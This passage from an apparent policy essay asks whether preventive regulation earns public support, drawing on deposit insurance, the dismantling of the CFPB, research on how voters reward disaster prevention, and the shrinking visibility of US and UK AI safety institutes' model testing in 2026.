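Deposit insurance complicates the idea that people can't see protective regulation. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US agency set up in 1933, guarantees deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each insured bank. Banks pay premiums to fund it. Few banks fail, so almost nobody draws on the guarantee in a given year. When a bank does fail, the FDIC usually arranges for another bank to take over the accounts, and customers may notice little more than the bank's new name. But every insured bank has to display an official sign where it takes deposits, stating the amount of the guarantee and that the US government backs it.

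A bank's deposit insurance sign partly meets the conditions for credit and blame in Arnold's account. It makes the policy visible, but not its main effect, which is that depositors don't panic. It does more for traceability, because it names the government and connects it to the customer's money before anything goes wrong. If the bank fails, the customer will already know who rescued her, but until then she sees no effect that she could trace to the government.

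The customer's proximity comes from having her own savings in the bank, not from the sign. A similar sign on a chatbot could tell users that a government institute had tested it, but wouldn't give them a personal stake they could quantify.

Unlike AI testing, deposit insurance also depends on people knowing about it. Its purpose is to stop bank runs, in which customers rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to. It removes the reason to join a run, but only for depositors who know they are covered. Runs can still happen when deposits exceed the insured limit. Most deposits at Silicon Valley Bank did, and the bank failed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Regulators then promised to protect the uninsured deposits too.

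A jailbreak test finds the same flaws whether or not users have heard of it, so publicizing AI testing is an extra expense with mainly political benefits. The FDIC, by contrast, would need its sign to reassure depositors even if it didn't care what voters thought of the agency.

None of this shows that the sign has won the FDIC loyal supporters. The agency has lasted for more than ninety years, but it has also had support from banks. The American Bankers Association opposed deposit insurance in 1933, but banks have since come to value the guarantee because it helps them attract deposits. This makes the sign's contribution hard to isolate.

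### A visible regulator under attack

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a better test of the second premise, that policies without loyal defenders are easier to undo, because its own leadership began to dismantle it in 2025. Congress created the bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, and made it responsible for about eighteen laws that had been split among other regulators. Those regulators existed mainly to keep banks sound. When Congress was preparing the Truth in Lending Act, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve Board told lawmakers that the Fed had no expertise in protecting consumers and didn't want the responsibility.

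The CFPB is unusually visible for a financial regulator. Anyone can complain to it about a bank or lender, and it passes the complaint to the company. SoRelle said in the 2021 interview that 97% or 98% of complaints got some assistance, at least an explanation. About 20% led to some kind of remedy. People who complain do so about their own money, and they know they have dealt with a government agency. The bureau handled about a million complaints in its first five years, and by 2025 it had sent companies more than 6.8 million.

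Most of the people the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau helped never filed a complaint with it. According to SoRelle, the bureau's enforcement work returned roughly $21 billion to more than 200 million consumers. That averages about $100 each over more than a decade, which is easy to miss.

The effect of the public complaint database also fits SoRelle's theory rather well. *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (Dou and Roh, 2023) found that after the CFPB published complaints, banks with more of them received fewer mortgage applications. People used the government's information to choose a different bank, which helps them and punishes bad lenders but creates no constituency for the CFPB.

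Polls nevertheless show broad approval. Lake Research Partners and Chesapeake Beach Consulting's *New Bipartisan Polling Shows Support for Financial Regulation* (2023) reported overwhelming support for the bureau's mission across the political spectrum, in line with more than ten years of earlier research. In March 2025, with the cuts under way, Americans for Financial Reform's *Survey on Financial Regulation* (2025) found that 82% of adults, and 79% of Republicans, thought financial regulation important. Americans for Financial Reform campaigns for the CFPB, and its pollsters described the bureau's mission as preventing deceptive and abusive practices just before asking whether people favoured it. Answers to such a question are better evidence that people like the idea of the agency than that they had ever thought of it before.

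### Who stopped the cuts

In February 2025 the CFPB's new acting leadership emailed staff to stop work on rules, investigations, enforcement and supervision. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reported at the time that the National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the staff, had sued. A judge issued an injunction in March. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later counted terminations equal to 88% of the workforce, many of them held up by the litigation. According to Banking Dive's report on the audit, the bureau had also dropped at least half of its enforcement actions and withdrawn dozens of measures meant to protect consumers. The bureau declined to meet GAO's auditors, citing the court case.

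Congress made the cuts harder to reverse with its 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which nearly halved the amount the CFPB may draw from the Federal Reserve, its main source of money. The bureau kept its legal powers, but Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO Details CFPB Reorganization, Funding Cuts, and Litigation* (2026) calls the funding cut a durable constraint, whatever the courts decide about staff.

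In 2026 the leadership proposed a smaller cut, of 67% of the workforce. In June the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2025 injunction and blocked the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The union and the bureau then agreed to postpone mass layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director, and a judge ratified the agreement in July (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The delay may be short, because by September a Senate committee had advanced the nominee on a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

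The union and the courts stopped the mass layoffs at the CFPB. The union had members who would lose their jobs and lawyers to represent them, and Congress had given the bureau legal duties that a judge could enforce. Millions of people had filed complaints with the bureau and most Americans approved of it, but that gave them no comparable way to intervene. SoRelle concludes that people like the bureau when asked about it but take little political action to support it. Members of Congress hear from companies that want a weaker regulator and from hardly anyone on the other side.

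The courts saved much less of the bureau's work. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies and dismissed or withdrawn 57% of its enforcement cases. It had started one enforcement case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Almost 40% of the staff, 679 people, had retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026. The bureau told GAO that the changes were meant to reduce the burden of regulation and respect the legal limits on its authority. Legum, Crosby and Sims (2026) conclude in *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* that the agency "is no longer functioning". GAO does not go that far, and the complaint service still exists, but it is a fair description of enforcement.

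State attorneys general can enforce federal financial law themselves, so some enforcement can continue without the CFPB. SoRelle warns that they have fewer resources and that people's protection would depend on where they live. The CFPB has made their job harder by withdrawing from joint enforcement and multistate examinations. She also points out that companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Some might eventually want a federal regulator back for that reason, though probably a mild one.

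On the second premise, the CFPB's experience suggests that public approval and even heavy use do little to protect an agency, while a small group with a legal claim can protect part of it. This is only one case, and an unusual one. The president's appointees opposed the bureau's work, the financial industry had long wanted it weaker, and a single director can change its direction without persuading a board. Under those conditions, more vocal public support might also have failed to protect it.

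The way the bureau was cut is still a warning for AI safeguards. It stopped examining many companies, which didn't require anyone to repeal a consumer protection law. A bank's customers can't notice the end of an examination they never knew about. A government could weaken an AI safety institute in the same way, by testing fewer models while keeping the institute's name and website.

The parts of the CFPB that people do use have attracted more organised protest. In March 2026 a coalition of consumer groups objected that changes to the complaint system had made it much less useful (*Consumer Response Intake Form and Process*, 2026). Bracken (2026), in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*, reports that the bureau didn't answer GAO's questions about how it maintains and analyses data in the altered system. The bureau's general counsel called the matter a "non-existent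 issue". The day after GAO published its findings, House Financial Services Committee Democrats cited them in *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026) as evidence that the administration was harming consumers.

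## Why prevented disasters earn little credit

Someone who complained to the CFPB about a bank fee knew that something had gone wrong and that a government agency had dealt with it. A successful AI safeguard gives nobody that experience. If government testers find a flaw that would have let an attacker use a model to break into a hospital's network, and the company fixes it, the hospital's staff have an ordinary week. They can't tell whether the fix prevented an attack or nobody would have attacked anyway.

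In principle, people could still learn from the lack of disasters, because a long period without one is a little more likely if the protection works. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much they could learn.

### What a quiet year is worth as evidence

Suppose the chance of a serious AI incident in any year is 2% without a safeguard and 1% with one that works. A voter knows both figures but doesn't know whether this safeguard works, so she starts at even odds. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by the probability of what she observed if the safeguard works, divided by the probability of the same observation if it does nothing.

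For a year without an incident, the ratio is 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, which raises her confidence that the safeguard works from 50% to 50.3%. To reach 75% confidence, or odds of 3 to 1, she needs *n* incident-free years in a row, where (0.99/0.98)ⁿ = 3. That gives *n* = ln 3 / ln(0.99/0.98), or about 108 years.

If a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 2% to 1%, a single incident halves an observer's odds that it works and cancels the evidence from about 68 quiet years. Starting from even odds, she would need about 108 quiet years in a row to reach 3 to 1. Even a working safeguard lets through about one incident a century, so the chance of a run that long is only about 34%. Allowing for incidents, she would have to wait about 350 years on average to reach 3 to 1.

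These results depend heavily on how common the harm is:

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Yearly chance with it | Quiet years to go from even odds to 3 to 1 | Quiet years cancelled by one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 2,200 | about 1,400 |
| 2% | 1% | 108 | 68 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 60 | 127 |
| 10% | 5% | 20 | 13 |
| 20% | 10% | 9 | 6 |
| 50% | 25% | 3 | 2 |

Making the safeguard much better helps less than one might expect. If it prevents 90% of incidents instead of half, the voter still needs 60 quiet years, and a single failure then cancels out more than a century of good record. People learn faster when the hazard is more frequent. Residents of a town that floods every other year will soon find out whether their new wall works.

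Comparing places also helps. A hundred similar places with the safeguard would together accumulate those 350 years of experience in about three and a half years, if their risks were independent. Such a comparison is hard to arrange for AI because companies release the same model in many countries at once.

People who can see the steps before a disaster learn even faster. A tester who breaks through a model's protections on Monday and fails on Friday, after a fix, has good evidence that the fix worked and can collect more the following week. Voters don't see this evidence, but incident reports that covered near misses would show them some of it.

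The calculation also favors the safeguard by assuming the voter knows that the danger is real. Suppose instead that she gives equal weight to three possibilities: the safeguard works, it does nothing, or there was never any threat. After 108 years without a disaster, she should put the chance that there was never a threat at 69%, and the chance that the safeguard works at 23%, down from 33%. A long run without disasters can therefore weaken the case for protection against a danger that people already doubt, even if the protection prevented those disasters.

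### How American voters rewarded disaster spending

Floods, fires and storms are common enough in the United States for researchers to study how voters respond to prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across the country's roughly 3,100 counties.

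The study added up two kinds of federal spending in each county over the three years before an election. Relief included grants for clearing debris and payments to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes. The study estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending. It compared each county with itself at other elections and adjusted for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result in the county.

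Healy and Malhotra found that increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the president's party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points. They estimated that, at average levels of spending, a 1% rise in relief across the country, about $122 million over four years, would gain the party about 4,500 votes, or one for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and the estimate was slightly below zero.

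Relief spending may not have won all the votes it appears to have won. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party got more relief, about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the vote. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the earlier vote, but a president who sends money to supportive counties may also be courting their voters in other ways. The lack of reward for preparedness spending is harder to explain this way, because counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party did not get more of it.

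The voters' indifference looks expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the next term by 0.105%. About $6.7 million of spending therefore avoided about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. The protection also lasts beyond that term. Assuming it wears out by 6% a year and discounting later savings by 4% a year, they put the total saving at about $15 for each dollar spent.

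The popular $15 figure is less exact than it sounds. The reported standard error for the 0.105% implies a range of about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, presumably including the most urgent, so the next project might save less. Even $3 would still be a good return. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

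Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters behaved this way because a project's benefits arrived after the president who paid for it had left office. They found that voters gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within a single term. Larger projects, which should be easier to notice, also earned no more credit than small ones.

Relief spending won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Grants to local governments for jobs such as clearing debris won none, although anyone can see whether a street has been cleared. This weakens the hope that making AI safeguards visible will be enough, because they are also a collective good and send nobody a payment. Healy and Malhotra couldn't tell whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to individuals, because only 0.4% of it was paid that way.

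Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had never heard about the preparedness work. Some of their examples suggest that voters' awareness matters. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in deciding how to prepare. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties between 1996 and 2000, relative to other counties. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, and the programme was credited with limiting the damage there.

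A disaster elsewhere can also make people value prevention for a while. Experts had warned for years that levees in California's Central Valley were unsafe. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Two-thirds of voters in Los Angeles County supported it, though most of the work would not protect them.

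In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but the change in wording can hardly explain such a large drop.

### Rational reasons to withhold credit

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) used a formal model to show that rational voters could behave in much the same way. Voters in the model don't know politicians' motives, and they know less than politicians do about whether prevention is needed. A corrupt politician can profit from the spending, perhaps by steering contracts to friends.

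Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 politicians are honest and that prevention is worth paying for 30% of the time. Honest politicians spend on it only when it is worthwhile, and corrupt ones always spend. On average, 24 honest politicians and 20 corrupt ones will spend on prevention. A voter who sees the spending should lower her estimate that the politician is honest from 80% to about 55%. If she sees no spending, she can be sure he is honest.

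An honest politician who expects voters to punish spending on prevention has a reason not to spend, even when prevention is needed. In the outcome that Gailmard and Patty describe, voters know that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters. They still re-elect those incumbents at very high rates, and they would punish anyone who spent more.

Voters' suspicion that prevention money is wasted needs a different remedy from the lack of evidence in the Bayes example. Telling suspicious voters how much the government has spent could make matters worse. Someone they trust would have to confirm that the work was needed. An AI safety institute could face similar suspicion because outsiders can't inspect most of its tests. It probably has fewer opportunities for corruption than a dam-building programme, but people might still suspect that it exaggerates dangers to protect its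 budget.

Voters may also have a sensible reason to reward relief. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) uses a formal model to show that a shock such as a disaster can change how people vote even if they don't blame the incumbent for it, because it gives them new information about the incumbent. People can watch how their leaders respond to a flood, but they have no such opportunity in a year when the levee holds.

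### Evidence that people want prevention

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) present the strongest challenge to the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured election results but never asked people what they wanted. To find out, they surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023.

When the 2021 survey asked which kind of disaster spending government should prioritise, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Overall support for spending more on prevention held up even though the question mentioned that taxes might have to rise.

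People often endorse sensible-sounding ideas they have never thought about, and Gilens and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked people to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. Later, the researchers gave everyone arguments for both sides. Support for each priority fell slightly after people read the opposing arguments, but prevention still led relief by 0.72 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

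Gilens and colleagues also asked about an imaginary governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention or more relief, or refused to do so. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief, the opposite of what happened in real elections. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

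People can express support in a survey without giving anything up, so the researchers also looked at real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Eleven of these were referendums that a legislature had put on a general election ballot. Voters approved nine of the 11 (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. At that rate, about eight would have passed. The result is good evidence that voters don't regularly reject prevention, but it doesn't show that they especially favor it.

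California's 2006 flood bond, one of the 12, appears in both papers. Healy and Malhotra use it to show that people needed Katrina before they would act, while Gilens and colleagues use it to show that people will pay for prevention, and they can both be right. A ballot measure also solves the problem of attention, because voters learn what the project is and what it costs just before they decide.

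Experiencing a disaster seems to make little difference to people's support for preparedness spending. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People who had lived through disasters gave no more to preparedness than people who hadn't, whether the researchers measured experience by people's own accounts or by records of damage and injuries in their county.

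A few sentences of information had a clearer effect. People who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more than people who had read nothing on the subject, who gave about $44 million on average. The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and among people with and without experience of disasters. But respondents answered right after reading an unusually dramatic example, so the effect may be smaller and shorter-lived outside a survey.

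Bechtel and Mannino argue that a disaster teaches people about the danger but not about which policy would have dealt with it better. A family whose house has flooded knows that rivers rise, but not what a dam would have cost or how much water it would have kept out. Similarly, a serious AI incident might frighten people without making them value model testing, unless somebody explains what testing could have caught.

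The typical respondent in Bechtel and Mannino's study gave 48% of the money to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino treat this as a sign of limited public enthusiasm, while Gilens and colleagues count it as support. Gilens and colleagues have the better argument, because a nearly equal split would be a very large change from actual spending. Bechtel and Mannino themselves report that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

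Politicians may underestimate how much voters care about disaster preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators and found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, respondents who learned what their state spent on preparedness and relief thought both budgets should be about six times as large. The legislators, however, typically believed that voters cared more about relief. They also said they paid less attention to voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief.

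That mistake could sustain itself, because a legislator who thinks voters don't care about prevention has little reason to talk about it, and voters who never hear about it can't reward it. Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the *Politics of Disaster Prevention* study, said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials who expect voters to punish such spending are wrong. His conditions were that the spending must not be wasteful, the project should have support from both parties, and officials have to explain what it is for.

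### How people can want prevention and not reward it

The surveys and the election results conflict less than they appear to, because survey respondents and actual voters had different information. In the experiment with the imaginary governor, people read that a particular politician had paid for prevention and how much it cost. Actual voters rarely learn either fact. Gilens and colleagues draw this conclusion, noting that voters reward prevention more than relief when both are equally easy to observe. News organisations mostly cover disasters after they happen, which is also when politicians hand out relief.

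An experiment in southern Malawi, where rivers flood almost every year, helps show which information matters to voters. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, interviewed 810 people in 36 villages in 2018. Each person chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament, whose records on a recent flood varied at random. Participants learned separately whether a candidate had worked hard on a preparedness plan and whether the plan had limited the damage, along with similar details about relief.

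Candidates gained more support for effort on relief than for effort on preparedness. But people valued a preparedness plan that had limited the damage about as much as relief that had reached the village. Hartmann concludes that voters want prevention but expect attempts at it to fail. He also found tentative evidence that this expectation can change, as people who happened to see more candidates whose hard work had succeeded gave more credit for effort on preparedness.

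Hartmann found no sign that suspicion of corruption caused the pessimism. That counts somewhat against Gailmard and Patty's explanation, as does the American survey, in which few people thought the risk of misspent money was a strong reason to prefer relief. But Hartmann's study doesn't test the explanation directly, because Hartmann told people whether each candidate had a record of corruption, while voters in the formal model have to guess.

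Visiting the disaster site was the most popular thing a candidate in the experiment could do. A visit doesn't rebuild houses or prevent floods, but everyone can see who came. When a flood is prevented, there is no disaster site where a candidate can be seen.

An actual voter would need to learn that the preventive work happened, that it made a difference, and who was responsible. Gilens and colleagues told people about the work and the politician, and Hartmann also told them about the results. Voters learn almost none of this from ordinary experience. Even if they hear about the work, they would find out only slowly whether it helped, as the Bayes example shows, and traceability fails when there is no effect to trace.

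Lack of information may not be the whole explanation. People who have lost a home tend to press hard for relief, whereas the benefits of prevention are spread across the population. Gilens and colleagues suggest that officials may respond more to a small, vocal group than to a large majority with milder views. If so, better publicity would lead voters to give more credit for prevention but might not change what politicians do.

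The first premise, that hidden policies earn little loyalty, is therefore only partly true of policies that prevent harm. The election results support it in that voters give little credit to the people and agencies that provide prevention. But many voters want prevention and will back it when offered the choice. A minister who quietly closed an AI safety institute would probably lose few votes. If an opponent made the closure an issue, the public might care more than the minister expected.

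People may not want AI testing as much as they want flood defences. Nearly everyone accepts that rivers flood, and a levee is easy to picture. The worst outcomes that safety institutes test for, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, have no comparable history, so people may reasonably wonder whether the danger exists. The American surveys also asked about paying higher taxes for protection, but not about accepting a chatbot that refuses more requests or waiting several months for a better one.

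## How visible AI testing and safety institutes are

The third premise is that AI safeguards are hidden in the relevant way. This is partly because a chatbot looks the same to its users whether or not a government has tested it, and partly because of decisions about what to publish. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on two American models they had tested before release, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two years later, an American would have had trouble learning what her government had found in the newest models.

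### One test, from agreement to release

Government testers get access to models through voluntary agreements, because neither institute can force a developer to hand one over. In May 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. These let the government evaluate models both before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That same month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the agreements and gave no explanation, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports.

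The rules behind the testing then became secret too. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had sued over the missing details (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI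 Testing Framework*.

Once they have access, the testers try to measure what the model could do for an attacker. Developers often give the US centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that evaluators from other agencies may take part, and that the agreements allow for work in classified settings. The public sees nothing during the testing, though it can sometimes read about the methods afterwards.

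*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is informative for people who work in computer security, but most other readers would mainly learn that a Chinese model they have never used is worse at hacking than the American ones. In one test, the model, made by Moonshot AI, had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In another test, designed by Carnegie Mellon University, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses to run web pages. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average.

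The testers then report to the developer, normally in private, as the UK institute did with OpenAI in 2025. Trump's order created a process that may be even less open. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, describes it as a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, to be run by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The director of the NSA decides when to share an assessment with AI developers and researchers, so even the company might not learn how its model did.

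Transformer points out that no law obliges AI firms, or anyone in the federal government, to listen to the centre. Users can't see whether a change in a model came from a government test. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will check on them.

Outsiders can first look for evidence of this testing when a model is released, in its system card. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British testers are better at finding them. That may be true, but a card records only what the company chose to disclose, and in 2025 OpenAI credited the US centre with finding two serious vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Private groups such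 as METR and Apollo Research also did some of the outside testing in these cards, and that work gives readers no reason to credit government.

In 2026 the US government made two decisions that AI users could easily notice and trace to Washington. It imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which went offline, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre had a marginal role in both. It seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the shutdown, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. In August a letter from a group of senators, released by Senator Warner's office (2026), warned the administration against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" and asked for a clear public framework. For most people, the visible part of government's role in AI safety that summer was therefore the loss of a product,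 without a published test result that might have justified it.

### The American centre

The Biden administration launched the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The institute's future looked doubtful when Trump returned to office in January 2025. That February, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, and the institute had many of them because it was little more than a year old.

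In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the U.S. AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as noted in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that one of its new jobs was to guard against foreign governments imposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" on American technology.

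CAISI changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government began to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. Social Security has kept its name since 1935, but someone who read about the AI Safety Institute in 2024 would now need to work out that CAISSI is the same body.

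The leadership has changed even faster. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer links this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

In November 2026, the US centre for AI safety was receiving $10 million a year and had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

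Critics of the new arrangement fear that politics will influence decisions on matters such as hacking and bioweapons, and that someone will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Events in 2026 so far favour the critics. The White House had already removed one director, the administration had restricted the centre's reports, and the promised benefits had not yet appeared. But the optimists are right that the centre had little influence to lose, since it played only a small part in the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6. Greater influence inside government still wouldn't make its work more visible to voters. It might make responsibility clearer, since voters find it easier to blame a president than a division of NIST. But the arrangement would have to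 be official and public, because an informal request that became known through anonymous sources does little for traceability.

### What the centre stopped publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

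That is too sweeping, because the centre continued to publish some things:

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| 8 July | A 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model |
| 23 July | The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute |
| October | Ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, written with the NSA and CISA |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring how much a model adds to what people can do without it, open for comment until February 2027 |

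NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) and the draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) are guidance for companies and evaluators on how to do their work. A voter would not learn from either how a particular model performed.

So the halt seems to apply to model assessments, and even those did not stop immediately. The newest assessment in NIST's news listing in early December was July's report on Kimi K3, but the listing omits at least the GLM-5.2 report and may have other gaps. Both July reports were about Chinese models, as were the centre's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 in April 2026.

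American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released half a year earlier. For the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. That is a sensible way to compare models, but it can't show ChatGPT users how well the safeguards on their version work.

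There are good reasons to publish less about American models, since reports could help attackers and companies may share less if they expect to read about it later. But these are better reasons to hold back details than to withhold whole reports. The joint reports of 2024 show that an institute can publish results for a named American model, and the UK institute still does.

### Questions from Congress and the bill to make the centre permanent

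Some people noticed when the centre's reports were at risk, and a few of them were in Congress.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 30 June asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help American researchers and businesses, and cited the centre's work on security holes in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Companies that read that work could avoid unsafe products.

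On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the specific reasons for removing Burns and Fall, deleting the information about the testing agreements and blocking the reports. Fall had officially resigned, but Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to study the subject and publish results where appropriate under the administration's 2025 AI plan. He asked for answers by 1 September.

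Both letters are based largely on competition with China. Neither Budd nor Khanna wrote that constituents had demanded the reports, and probably few had. A small audience found the reports useful, and some of those readers had access to people in power. If all the testing had been secret from the start, Congress would have had less reason to object when the reports stopped.

The centre's responsibilities are not currently written into law. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would change this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The committee's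 chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure.

The bill would also change the centre's name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, a fourth name with the same initials as the second.

After the committee vote, the bill still has to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. If it has not become law when the new Congress takes over in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. Transformer expects a law would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to get rid of. The CFPB's experience suggests this protection would be real but limited. The bureau's legal duties helped its staff union block mass layoffs, but the bureau still closed most of its examinations.

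Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broader bill under which the centre would license private organisations to audit AI models. Companies would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. This would be a submerged policy in Mettler's sense, because the government would work through private organisations. A company could advertise that it had passed an independent audit without mentioning that the government required one.

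### The UK institute

The British institute began as a taskforce that received £100 million from the government in early 2023. In February 2025 it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus notes that the institute had earlier promised to study bias and misinformation. Like its American counterpart, it has no direct power to regulate.

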